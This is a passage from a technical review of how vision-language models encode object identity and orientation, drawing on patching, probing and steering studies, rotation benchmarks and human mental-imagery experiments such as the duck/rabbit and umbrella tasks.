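| Cui and colleagues | layers 0–19 | layers 20–22 | layers 23–27 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | up to layer 20 | layers 23–29 | from layer 30 |

Patching in the middle range of layers makes the model name whatever its own picture shows at the location that was relevant in the other run. Patching in later layers makes it give the other run's answer. A square's colour must already be available at the image positions before layer 23, because the model can still retrieve it once it has the location. Looking at the last position alone could therefore wrongly suggest that Qwen2-VL only begins to encode the colour at layer 23.

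### The heads that carry the object

Gandikota and colleagues also traced which components retrieve information about the object. Attention heads move information between positions, and Qwen3-VL-8B's language model has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers. A head computes a query at one position, compares it with keys at earlier positions, and copies a weighted mixture of the values at those positions.

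Gandikota and colleagues gave a model pictures containing drawings of objects from a set of sixteen, with questions in English, German, French or Chinese. They saved the outputs of 32 heads from a run on one picture and inserted them into a run on a different picture with a question in a different language. In 86.1 per cent of cases, the model then named the object from the first picture in the language of the second question. Inserting the outputs of 32 random heads never had this effect. The outputs of the selected heads thus carry the object in a form that is not yet a word in any particular language, and separate heads determine the language.

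Another set of 32 heads, which the same study had identified on the letter task, made the model name the other run's object in only 9.8 per cent of cases. In 15.5 per cent, the model instead named the object that its own picture showed at the other run's location. Heads that retrieve a letter therefore partly transmit a location when the model has to name a drawing. Whether a component carries identity can thus depend on what kind of thing the model has to identify.

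The 86.1 per cent result is strong evidence that information specific to the object passes through these heads to the answer. Gandikota and colleagues did not change the vision encoder, so the result does not show at what stage the object became identifiable. A few distinguishing features might be enough to choose the right name from sixteen possible objects.

### Readable but inert, influential but hard to read

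The image positions that affect the answer are not always the ones that a probe can read best. Huang and Chang (2025) showed this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a small vision transformer, the same general type of network as CLIP's image encoder. They trained it to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes. The network has 12 layers and takes its answer from a summary token that doesn't belong to any particular patch.

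One experiment used a picture of two objects, A and B, and a copy without B. Inserting B's token from the first picture into the run on the second changed the model's count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. This is expected, since it amounts to adding an object. Inserting A's token in the middle layers also changed the count from 1 to 2, even though A was in both pictures. Inserting A's token from the second picture into the run on the first changed the count from 2 to 1. A's token must therefore have carried some information about the whole picture.

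Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from individual tokens, and compared the results with the effects of patching:

| Token | Layers | How well a probe reads the count | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | middle | poorly | yes |
| Object A | final | above 90 per cent | no |
| Summary token | middle | above 90 per cent | no |
| Summary token | final | well | yes |

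They suggest that the summary token is still collecting information from the object tokens in the middle layers, so a change to an object token can still reach the answer, while later input overwrites a change to the summary token. By the final layers the summary token has stopped collecting this information, so the count in the object tokens no longer affects the answer. They call this account preliminary, but they found the same pattern in 20 pairs of pictures.

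The tokens that influenced the answer in the middle layers may still contain information about the count, even though the probe scored poorly there. The probe had to choose among ten counts from a single token, after training on only 750 pictures. A patch needs much less information to change the answer from 1 to 2, perhaps only a signal that other objects are present. Tests with larger counts support this. When Huang and Chang inserted the rectangle's token from a picture of four objects into a run on the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2. Adding the tokens of one square raised it to 3 at most, and adding those of two squares never raised it to 4.

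Object class could behave in the same way as count. Neo and colleagues found object names at image positions in late layers of LLaVA, but those names could have as little effect on the answer as the final object tokens in the counting network. Names were hard to read in some middle layers of Gemma and Qwen3-VL, yet those layers may still contribute to naming. The layer where a probe reads identity best is therefore not necessarily the layer where identity affects the answer. Qi and Jiang's probe score also doesn't measure how much LGI's naming module relied on AIT.

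### Edited states that no picture produces

An edit can put a network into a state that no picture would produce, and the network's reaction to it may then say little about normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example. A layer with four units has these states:

- class A: $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$
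- class B: $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$

The next layer contains a unit that computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The silent unit is zero for all four states, so it never affects the output on natural inputs. To steer from B to A, one adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The first B state then becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the silent unit rises to 0.5. The network outputs "A", but only because of a unit that no natural A activates. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited state back to the region between the two natural A states, the output was no longer "A".

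Patching can create unnatural states too. Suppose a class's states fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of a state at the circle's right edge with the second coordinate of a state at its top gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods produced such unnatural states in real language models, but they stress that these states are not always harmful. For example, if the next layer ignores the direction in which the state moved, nothing downstream changes.

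Some image experiments are less exposed to this problem than others. When Salazar and colleagues replaced all the image activations with those from another real picture, each image position held an activation that the model produces naturally, although the question positions still reflected the old picture. Rajaram and colleagues, by contrast, added the same vector everywhere, including the background, where a pizza would rarely appear in an ordinary photograph. The answers remained coherent, which is reassuring, but Grant and colleagues' toy network also gives an ordinary answer through an abnormal pathway.

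### Backup routes

Blocking the route a model normally uses may not reduce its accuracy if another route carries the same information. In patching experiments, Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B normally recognises objects by drawing on the image from the answer position, but blocking this route did not reduce its recognition accuracy. In another test, they replaced the image with random noise and inserted the question activations from a run on the original. The model then named the object correctly in all tests with simple shapes and in 81.9 per cent of those with photographs. The question positions therefore contain a usable copy of the object's identity, although the model doesn't normally rely on it. Salazar and colleagues conclude that ablation can show what a model could do rather than what it normally does.

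Gandikota and colleagues found a similar backup in the letter task. They identified 32 heads that normally retrieve the letter from the image. Blocking those heads from the image left 88.2 per cent of answers intact, because positions between the question and the answer also contained information about the letter. Blocking both routes left only 2.6 per cent intact. An ablation that does no harm is therefore weak evidence that a layer or head is not involved, unless the researcher has also looked for other routes.

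### A class or its correlates

A steering vector may change the named object without containing anything that deserves to be called a category. Photographs of pizzas differ from photographs of chickens in colour, texture and setting, and the average difference includes all of this. Suppose that a layer's activations are $c\,u + f\,w$, where $u$ is a direction for the class and $w$ a direction for some typical feature, such as melted cheese. The steering vector is then

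$$\mu_B - \mu_A = (c_B - c_A)\,u + (\bar{f}_B - \bar{f}_A)\,w .$$

The vector will work just as well if the later layers don't use $u$ and identify pizzas by their cheese. The roast chicken and the picnic look like results of such a mixture, because changing only the label would not obviously give a live chicken crisp brown skin before it became a pizza.

For 6s and 9s, the steering vector would mostly change the encoded position of the loop, so it could change the network's answer from "nine" to "six" even in a layer that encodes only strokes.

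Murphy and Brostow derive their vectors from words instead of averaged photographs, so accidental features of a photo collection are less of a concern. But their method finds whatever direction makes the model more likely to say "elephant", which could include grey skin and a trunk. They asked ten questions about visual attributes without mentioning the class, and the steered answers matched the new object in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent without steering. Some of this could happen even if the vector carried only the label, because a language model can guess from the label "elephant" that the animal is grey. However, adding text to the prompt instead of steering shifted only 17 to 21 per cent of the answers, so the vector probably also carries some information about the object's appearance.

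The vector's effect also depends on what the picture contains. The vector for turning dogs into elephants works best on dogs. Vectors of this kind produced the new object in 38 per cent of unrelated photographs and 26 per cent of plain grey images. This suggests that subtracting the old object's direction removes something that is really there, although 26 per cent is still high for images that contain no object.

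### Harding's three criteria

Probes and edits each leave out something that people usually mean when they say that a layer represents a category. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines them. She suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
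- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Activations misrepresent a property if they lead the rest of the system to treat the input as having a label it doesn't have. Harding includes this criterion because a representation should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. She regards the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

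LLaVA-NeXT's image positions meet the first criterion for ImageNet classes, since Rajaram and colleagues could decode the class there with linear probes. The evidence for use is good in the early and middle layers, because adding a class difference changed the described object. But Rajaram and colleagues did not show that the later layers use the same information that the probes decoded. Harding's proposed test for use removes the information about a property and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, whereas they zeroed everything at the image positions or added vectors that may have contained much besides the class.

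As for misrepresentation, the example of hay bales described as a picnic shows that changing the representation at the image positions can make the model describe something that isn't there, but this error was artificial. A more telling test would take photographs that LLaVA-NeXT misnames without intervention and check whether the image positions already encode the wrong class, and whether correcting it there corrects the answer.

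In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiment with pictures of blue bananas, linear probes could identify the visible colour about as well when a model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". By Harding's definition, the probed activations probably did not misrepresent the banana. The error arose later, when the model resolved the conflict between the colour in the picture and the usual colour of bananas.

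Some philosophers reject parts of this scheme. *Representation in large language models* argues, in a 2025 reply to Harding, that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds redundant for the beliefs of language models. The use criterion is less controversial, and *Use and usability* reports that some philosophers think use separates genuine representations from states that merely carry information.

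A layer can meet all three criteria without containing a separate label for the digit. The layer with two numbers, for loop position and stroke width, meets the first two. It also meets the third, because it can misrepresent a digit: if a 6 is written so badly that its loop is near the top, the loop-position number causes the readout to output "nine". The layer would therefore count as representing the digit's identity, although it contains only a description of the strokes.

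## Rotated images: what current models encode about orientation and what they say

In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues gave general vision-language models almost the same task as LGI had in 2019, using strings that include 6s and 9s. They also showed each model the rotated string and tested whether it could read it, to distinguish failures to rotate from failures to read.

### Reading a turned string and predicting one

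The RotOutBench benchmark contains 342 pairs of strings and 68 pairs of pictures. The two images in each pair differ by a half turn. The strings are one to five characters long and use only 6, 9, b, q, d and p. The pictures come from the web and change meaning when turned upside down, as some drawings and direction signs do.

Write $\rho(c)$ for what the character $c$ becomes upside down, so that $\rho(6)=9$, $\rho(b)=q$ and $\rho(d)=p$, and the same in reverse. A half turn also reverses the order, so the turned version of a string is

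$$\text{rot}(c_1c_2\cdots c_n) = \rho(c_n)\cdots\rho(c_2)\,\rho(c_1).$$

Rotating an image of "bp6" by 180 degrees reverses the order of the characters to 6, p, b. It also turns the 6 into a 9, the p into a d and the b into a q, so the rotated image reads "9dq".

In the prediction test, a model sees only the original image and has to say what one would read if the image were rotated 180 degrees. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

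| Model | Reads original string | Reads turned string | Predicts turned string | Predicts turned picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.42 | 99.42 | 0.29 | 8.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.27 | 94.74 | 2.05 | 17.65 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.20 | 96.20 | 2.34 | 25.00 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.68 | 23.98 | 0.29 | 14.71 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 98.83 | 99.12 | 2.05 | 14.71 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 97.95 | 97.66 | 0.58 | 10.29 |
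| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.32 | 96.49 | 6.14 | 26.47 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.18 | 89.77 | 2.05 | 14.71 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.16 | 12.57 | 1.17 | 25.00 |

Even the low scores for predicting strings overstate what the models can do. The test includes all 36 two-character strings, and six of them, such as "69", read the same after a half turn. A model that ignored the question and copied the string would get those six right and score at least 1.75 per cent. Only MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored clearly higher.

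Some wrong answers show only half of the transformation. For "6b", which should become "q9", several models answered "b6", which reverses the order but leaves the characters upright. One answered "9q", which turns the characters but keeps the order. Stating the rule in the question did not help, as the best score was then 3.22 per cent.

The models did better on pictures. They recognised a rotated picture 41 to 59 per cent of the time when it was shown to them, but when they had to predict how a picture would look rotated and pick that version from four candidates, they scored 18 to 26 per cent, about the same as guessing.

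Wang, Liu and colleagues then removed the images and gave six of the models the strings as typed text. Four models could repeat every string, but none predicted the turned version more than 3.22 per cent of the time. The visual layers therefore can't be the only cause of the failure. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) supports this conclusion. It describes turns in words to LLaMA2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Probes could read the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99 per cent accuracy in most layers but read the resulting orientation poorly, suggesting that the activations contain the instruction but not its outcome.

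### Inside Qwen3.5-VL-9B

Wang, Liu and colleagues looked inside one of the models, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, while it was predicting a turned string. At every layer of the language model, they took the representation at the answer position and measured how similar it was to the representation in three other runs:

- The model reads the turned image.
- The model reads the turned image, with a prompt explaining that someone has already rotated it.
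- The model predicts the turned string from typed text.

The representation was most similar to the one from the run with the turned image and the explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues infer that the model partly approaches the state it would be in if it were given the turned image.

They also applied the final output matrix at each layer, as in the logit lens, and computed a margin

$$M_\ell = S_\ell(\text{turned string}) - S_\ell(\text{original string}),$$

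where $S_\ell$ is the average score of a string's tokens at layer $\ell$. The margin became negative in late layers, which means that the output moved back towards the original string. At no stage did the turned string have a stable lead in most examples.

The evidence about the output is stronger than the evidence about the hidden state. None of the three comparison runs had the model read the original image, so the similarity scores cannot show that the representation is closer to the turned string than to the original. The prediction prompt and the closest run's prompt also both mention rotation, which could explain much of the similarity, particularly since the same turned image with an ordinary reading prompt was a worse match.

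Unlike Qwen's readout, LGI's followed the rotation, but the two networks worked under very different conditions. Qi and Wu trained LGI on the "rotate" command, using the visual vector of a real turned digit as the target. By the time LGI named the digit, the new vector had replaced the vector for the 9. Qwen has to answer immediately, while the visual tokens of the original string are still in its context. If it outputs the original string, it may be reading those tokens, so the error is poor evidence that its visual layers attach a persistent label to each character. Models that generate an internal image before they answer are a closer match to LGI's procedure.

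### Results on larger and newer models

All nine models in RotOutBench are small and open. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, some much larger, on similar strings rotated by 180 degrees, with four possible answers. The models averaged 26.1 per cent, and guessing would score 25 per cent. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 50.5 per cent and InternVL2.5-38B 51.4 per cent, so some larger models can do part of the task, at least when the right answer is among the options.

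Newer proprietary models have improved a good deal on other rotation tasks. On a 90-degree rotation task in *MultiView-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78 per cent. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), models scored between 3.5 per cent (GLM) and 40.1 per cent (Claude) on 90-degree mental rotation, and people scored only 46.4 per cent on the same questions.

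Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, reports that people score about 95 per cent on part of MindCube, which tests the ability to build a mental model of a space from a few views, and that frontier models score far lower. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the previous year's best models had failed, but put their geometric reasoning at the level of young children.

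None of these newer results measures how well a model predicts an upside-down string. The near-zero scores in RotOutBench therefore apply to small models that have to answer at once, and they don't establish a limit on vision-language models in general.

### How far has the object turned?

Rotating an image by 180 degrees leaves everything in it visible. Turning a chair on its base hides some parts and reveals others, but it is still a chair. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OR-Bench, a set of 2,109 questions about the second kind of rotation, built from turntable photographs of 73 products taken every five degrees.

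The twelve models tested were GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, three Qwen models, three InternVL models, Cosmos-Reason1-7B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. The table gives percentage accuracy on five of the eight tasks.

| Question | Guessing | Average model | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object rotated? | 50.0 | 87.8 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
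| By a small, medium or large angle? | 33.3 | 40.5 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| By less than, exactly or more than 90 degrees? | 33.3 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| By which of nine angles? | 11.1 | 21.7 | 34.6 | 56.5 |
| Which photograph shows it after a given turn? | 25.0 | 29.8 | 37.5 | 87.2 |

The high scores for detecting a rotation are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two images were identical whenever the right answer was "same orientation". A model only had to detect whether the images differed at all.

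When asked for the exact angle, three of the open models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, although these angles were correct for only a third of the questions. They still did so when Wang, Cai and colleagues removed the photographs, so the preference comes largely from text. GPT-5.4 chose these angles less often, in 69 per cent of cases.

Wang, Cai and colleagues then trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. The vision encoder processes the two photographs separately, so the probes received the absolute difference $|f_1 - f_2|$ between their averaged representations. At layer 8, the probes classified the angle as small, medium or large with 52 to 59 per cent accuracy, well above the models' own 32 to 42 per cent. Probes trained on randomly reassigned labels scored slightly below chance.

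Another probe used the vector $h$ from which the language model computes its answer. The model's output head and the probe both apply a matrix to this vector:

$$z_{\text{model}} = W_U h, \qquad z_{\text{probe}} = W_{\text{probe}}\, h .$$

For Qwen2.5-VL, the probe was right on the three-way angle question 54 per cent of the time, while the model's own answer was right 42 per cent of the time. For InternVL3.5, the figures were 44 and 32 per cent. Information about the angle had therefore reached the last step before the answer, but the output head did not fully use it.

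The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled examples of the same task. When Wang, Cai and colleagues trained it on photographs from another collection instead, its lead on this question shrank to about 7 percentage points for Qwen3-VL and 2.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, but grew from about 12 to 15 for InternVL3.5. The probe and the output head were about equally poor at identifying exact angles.

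The proposed remedy, RotationCue, trains a small decoder to extract the rough angle from layer 8 of the vision encoder and adds the result to the prompt as text. With this cue, the three models got 60 to 67 per cent of the three-way questions right. Qwen3-VL-8B's average over all eight tasks rose from 46.8 to 58.0 per cent, above GPT-5.4's 54.4. A cue taken from a different question slightly lowered the average, so the improvement depended on the cue's content, not its format. This is good evidence that the encoder retains the angle, but not that the language model normally uses it, because the decoder compares the two views.

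### The same letter at another angle

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch with flat shapes. They gave models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. For their main test, they rotated 1,623 handwritten characters by 10 to 90 degrees. The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 50 scripts, many of them rare or invented.

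Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 2 per cent of the truly rotated pairs, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-30B recognised about 14 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 55 per cent and GPT-5.2 recognised 70 per cent. Nine people made no mistakes on a smaller set of pairs from five scripts.

Most of the models answered "no" to nearly everything. When Qiu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-32B choose between two full descriptions instead, it recognised 89 per cent of the rotated pairs, but it also accepted most pairs of different characters. Rewording made little difference to Gemini's answers. GPT-5.2 was right 99.5 per cent of the time on photographs and failed mainly on letters and other sparse shapes.

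Qiu and colleagues also trained a linear probe on features from four vision encoders to predict the angle between a character and its rotated copy, and tested it on scripts absent from its training data. With nine possible angles, guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

| Encoder | Angle identified correctly (per cent) |
|---|---|
| SigLIP | 78.3 |
| CLIP | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder | 83.3 |
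| DINOv2 | 93.3 |

So the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B retains the angle, although the full model almost never recognises a rotated pair. But the probe only had to measure the rotation between characters that were known to match, while the model had to determine whether they matched, which might be harder for an unfamiliar script. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) compares more similar tasks. Linear models could predict an object's orientation from the encoders of LLaVA 1.5, LLaVA 1.6, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The paper therefore rejects the idea that the encoders discard orientation, but it does not establish why the full models do badly on such questions.

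A training experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that the problem lies after the encoder. They froze Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vision encoder and trained only the language model, using 3,729 sketches of things such as dogs and guitars, paired with simple descriptions. The training material contained no questions about rotation. Afterwards, the model recognised 81.5 per cent of rotated pairs of new sketches, up from 12.7 per cent, and still never accepted two different sketches as a match. Because the encoder was frozen, its output must already have contained enough information to match the pairs. However, the model may have learned to name both sketches and compare the names, which would have little to do with geometry.

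### Pose in the middle layers

In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) examined vision encoders layer by layer, using a classic psychology test in which people view two images of an unfamiliar object and decide whether the second shows the same object from another angle or its mirror image. The encoders were CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to sort photographs into named categories, each in three sizes. Each of the seven task variants had 20,000 pairs of images, which showed block figures, strings of text or tables with fruit.

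For each layer, a small nonlinear classifier compared the average patch vectors of the two images. Accuracy was usually highest in the middle layers and then declined, although CLIP and DINOv3 kept the information needed for text until the end. The ViT trained on categories did worst. Mason and colleagues suggest that learning categories tends to make a network discard pose information, since the label "dog" is the same whichever way the dog faces. Only the largest DINOv3 had any success with block figures turned freely in three dimensions, and only around layer 18.

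A layer could solve this task without encoding pose, by giving an object the same representation from every angle but a different one for its mirror image. A plot of the representations is better evidence that a layer encodes pose. Mason and colleagues turned a block figure through a full circle in small steps. In a good layer of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the representations followed a smooth ring ordered by angle, which is equivariance in Lenc and Vedaldi's sense. An early layer showed no such ring.

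Another network in the study, trained to fill in hidden parts of images, failed at every layer. LGI's encoder also learned by reconstructing images, so its top layer may not have been well suited to rotation. However, LGI only had to rotate flat digits, and its PFC was trained directly to do this.

*Mental Rotation or Pattern Matching?* tests whether a full vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, uses what it encodes about the angle, again with objects that were either rotated or mirrored. The model's preference for one answer over the other varied systematically with the angle, mainly when the object was rotated and not mirrored. The study found a direction in the middle layers along which activity varied with this preference. The more of this direction it removed, the less the angle affected the preference. Something related to the angle therefore influences the answer, which a probe alone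 could not have established. The study does not claim that LLaVA rotates objects as people do.

### Class and pose in the same layer

If a layer retains an object's orientation, it may look as though the layer has not yet reached the stage of encoding what the object is. This doesn't follow. Suppose a layer has three units,

$$r = (c,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta),$$

where $c$ is $+1$ for a dog and $-1$ for a cat, and $\theta$ is the angle at which the animal appears. Turning the image moves the last two numbers around a circle, like the ring in DINOv3, and leaves $c$ alone. One probe can read the class from this layer and another the angle, and neither result has any bearing on the other. The flattened manifolds that DiCarlo and Cox favoured work in the same way.

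The last layer of Qwen3-VL's vision encoder probably carries information about both what an object is and how far it has been turned. Murphy and Brostow added a small vector at that layer and changed which object the model named. Wang, Cai and colleagues used the same layer to classify an object's rotation as less than, exactly or more than 90 degrees. They were right about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Using layer 8, they were right 59 per cent of the time, so the encoder had made the angle harder to read by its last layer but had not removed it.

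For some pictures, the class depends on the orientation. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) rotated a version of the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. All five LLaVA-family models favoured words for the duck when the drawing was near its normal orientation. As it rotated, their preference shifted towards the rabbit, though the angle and sharpness of the change varied between models. When these models are shown the rotated picture, their answers can follow its orientation, as LGI's did.

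With 6s and 9s, a layer could even encode class and pose perfectly and still hide the digit's current name from a linear probe. Let $k$ be $+1$ for a digit that someone wrote as a 9 and $-1$ for one written as a 6, and let $o$ be $+1$ if it is upright and $-1$ if it is upside down. The image then looks like a 9 when

$$k \cdot o = +1$$

and like a 6 when the product is $-1$. No weighted sum of $k$ and $o$ can separate these two cases, for the same reason that no weighted sum could tell "same" from "different" pixels. A readout with one nonlinear step could do it easily.

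LGI's PFC is nonlinear, so it could in principle have turned an AIT encoding of "a 9, upside down" into "6". But it probably learned the names from upright digits only, where $o$ is always $+1$ and the name depends on $k$ alone, and a PFC that relied on $k$ would have answered "9". A larger model whose training included plenty of upside-down text could well learn to combine $k$ and $o$. A researcher who probed only for the current name would then miss a layer that contains everything needed to work it out.

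## Imagined figures: can they be renamed, and does that show an inner image?

LGI produced its own picture of a 9, rotated it and named the result. Psychologists had given people similar tasks decades earlier, because they disagreed about what a mental image contains. Some thought an image preserves an object's geometry, so a person can examine it and find something new. Others thought it is more like a description, which already specifies what the object is. On this second view, someone whose image amounts to the description "a duck" should not be able to find a rabbit in it.

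### A duck that stays a duck

In 1985, Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg tested whether people can reinterpret an imagined figure, using the duck/rabbit, a drawing in which the duck's bill doubles as the rabbit's ears. *Neither Pictures Nor Propositions* (Reisberg and Chambers, 1986) describes the procedure. Participants practised on other ambiguous figures, then saw the duck/rabbit for five seconds, which was long enough to memorise it but usually too short to find both animals. After the drawing was removed, they searched their mental image for the other animal, with hints about where to look. Finally, they drew the figure from memory and looked for the other animal in their own drawing.

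In three experiments, none of the 35 participants found the other animal in their mental image, but all 35 found it in their drawing. Ten people were also tested with the Necker cube, a line drawing that looks like a cube seen from above or from below. None of them could switch between the two views in imagination, but all could on paper.

Chambers and Reisberg concluded that an image comes with its interpretation and contains no raw material to reinterpret, which is close to the idea of a persistent label. But the drawings suggest a narrower conclusion. People who had seen only a duck could find a rabbit in the figure after drawing it from memory, and so could others who had never seen the original. The people who drew it must have remembered enough of the shape for a rabbit to be visible in the drawing, even though they could not use that memory to rename the image.

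Another experiment is closer to the upside-down 9. Reisberg and Chambers showed 15 people a series of abstract shapes and included an outline of Texas lying on its side. The participants imagined the shape and rotated it by 90 degrees, which set the map upright. They then learned that it resembled a familiar geographic form, but none could name it, although eight could after drawing it. When told to think of the left edge as the top instead of rotating the shape, seven out of 15 recognised Texas in their image.

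The proposed explanation is that people store a shape together with its top, and that rotation does not change which side counts as the top. On this account, a square turned 45 degrees is a tilted square, not a diamond. Similarly, someone could imagine turning a 9 upside down without recognizing the result as a 6.

### An umbrella from a D and a J

Some evidence already suggested that people can rename figures they have rotated in their minds. Roger Shepard and a colleague had found that people could quickly say which letter results from turning an N by 90 degrees (a Z). Chambers and Reisberg objected that people might run through the alphabet in their heads until they find a letter that fits. The objection is even stronger for a 9, since most people already know that it becomes a 6 when turned upside down.

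In *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) therefore used results that were hard to guess. In one task, people imagined a capital D, turned it 90 degrees to the left and put a capital J underneath. Many then reported an umbrella. The instructions were only verbal, so participants could not have noticed the umbrella in a picture.

In the most carefully controlled experiment, 12 students each worked through six such sequences and guessed the result after every step. Nobody guessed correctly after the first step. After the second step, three of the 72 guesses were correct, all for an hourglass that needed only one more rotation. The students' drawings showed that they had built the right figure in 48 of the 72 trials, and they named 23 of these 48 figures correctly without looking at a drawing.

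The success rate varied widely between figures. When students had built the figure correctly, they gave the intended name to 10 of 11 umbrellas and 8 of 9 musical notes, but to none of the 10 yield signs and clock faces combined. The experiment therefore shows that people can rename an imagined figure, but not that they can do so reliably.

An earlier experiment by Finke and colleagues is good evidence that the names came from the imagined shapes rather than the wording. When the students built a figure correctly, they gave the intended name 58 per cent of the time and another sensible name, such as "ice cream cone" for a heart, 12 per cent. In the 14 trials where they built something substantially different, they never gave a name that fitted the intended figure.

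Finke and colleagues use two machines as an illustration. Both film a checkerboard and report whether the pieces form an X, but one keeps only its report, while the other also keeps a record of where the pieces were. Once the board is gone, only the second machine can answer a new question, such as whether the pieces formed a tilted plus sign. People who imagine a D and a J and then find an umbrella in them must have kept something like that record. Their image may well have carried the label "a D on top of a J", but this did not prevent them from relabelling it as an umbrella.

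### Why some images are hard to rename

Finke and colleagues accepted the duck/rabbit result and tried to explain why their own differed. Their instructions had already specified how each part of the figure lay, so the students only had to recognise the parts as something else. Turning a duck into a rabbit also requires swapping front and back. In *Mental images can be ambiguous*, Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues likewise distinguish reinterpreting a figure's parts from changing its frame of reference (which side is the top or the front). They found that even the duck/rabbit can reverse in imagination under the right conditions.

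Hints help people rename an imagined figure. Ira Hyman and Ulric Neisser told people to treat the back of the animal's head as the front of another animal's head, and 11 of 20 then found the other animal in their image.

Brandimonte and Gerbino (1993), in *Mental image reversal and verbal recoding*, suspected that naming a figure makes its mental image harder to reverse. They showed adults the duck/rabbit for two seconds and later gave similar hints. Only 5 of the 20 people who had looked at it in silence reversed their image, compared with 13 of those who had repeated "la-la" while looking, which makes it hard to name things silently. In another experiment, 21 of 40 people reversed the image when they chanted during viewing, but only 5 of 40 did when they chanted while working on the image afterwards, the same as with no chanting.

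This suggests that a label can compete with the visual details when a person stores a figure, not that the image is only a label. However, the chanting made no difference when people saw the drawing for five seconds, so naming is unlikely to explain all the 1985 failures.

The nearest human equivalent to LGI's task uses figures that have another meaning when turned upside down. In *Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues* (Kamermans, Pouw and colleagues, 2017), people memorised such figures before learning that drawings can have two meanings, then mentally rotated the figures by 180 degrees. Of the 36 people who had not noticed the other meaning while memorising, 11 found it. Fred Mast and Stephen Kosslyn had earlier reported that 16 out of 36 people succeeded at a similar task, but their participants could look at fragments of the drawing while they imagined the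 rest.

So an imagined figure's name is not generally fixed, but a person's first interpretation of the figure can make a new name hard to find.

### The umbrella task for language models

Psychologists have often treated tasks like the umbrella as evidence that people manipulate something picture-like. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models an extended version with text-only instructions. They used the 12 original sequences, reworded for clarity, and 48 new ones that could not have been in the training data. One new sequence builds a computer mouse from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D.

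McCarty and Morales also tested 100 people, who each listened to 15 of the 60 sequences and were not allowed to draw. A separate group of 376 people rated how well each answer described a picture of the intended figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). McCarty and Morales also rated the answers, and their ratings made up half of each final score.

| Who or what answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
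| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales count o3 among the models that beat people, but its lead is not significant at their own corrected threshold. The three models above it have clearer leads.

The paper considers three explanations for the models' success. The models might reason purely with descriptions, they might use descriptions enriched by training on images, or they might form something like pictures. The paper favours some kind of description, partly because more written reasoning improved scores by so much. GPT-5 scored 2.04 with minimal reasoning and 3.35 with the most. Making o3 generate real images lowered its score, although this should help if the task requires pictures.

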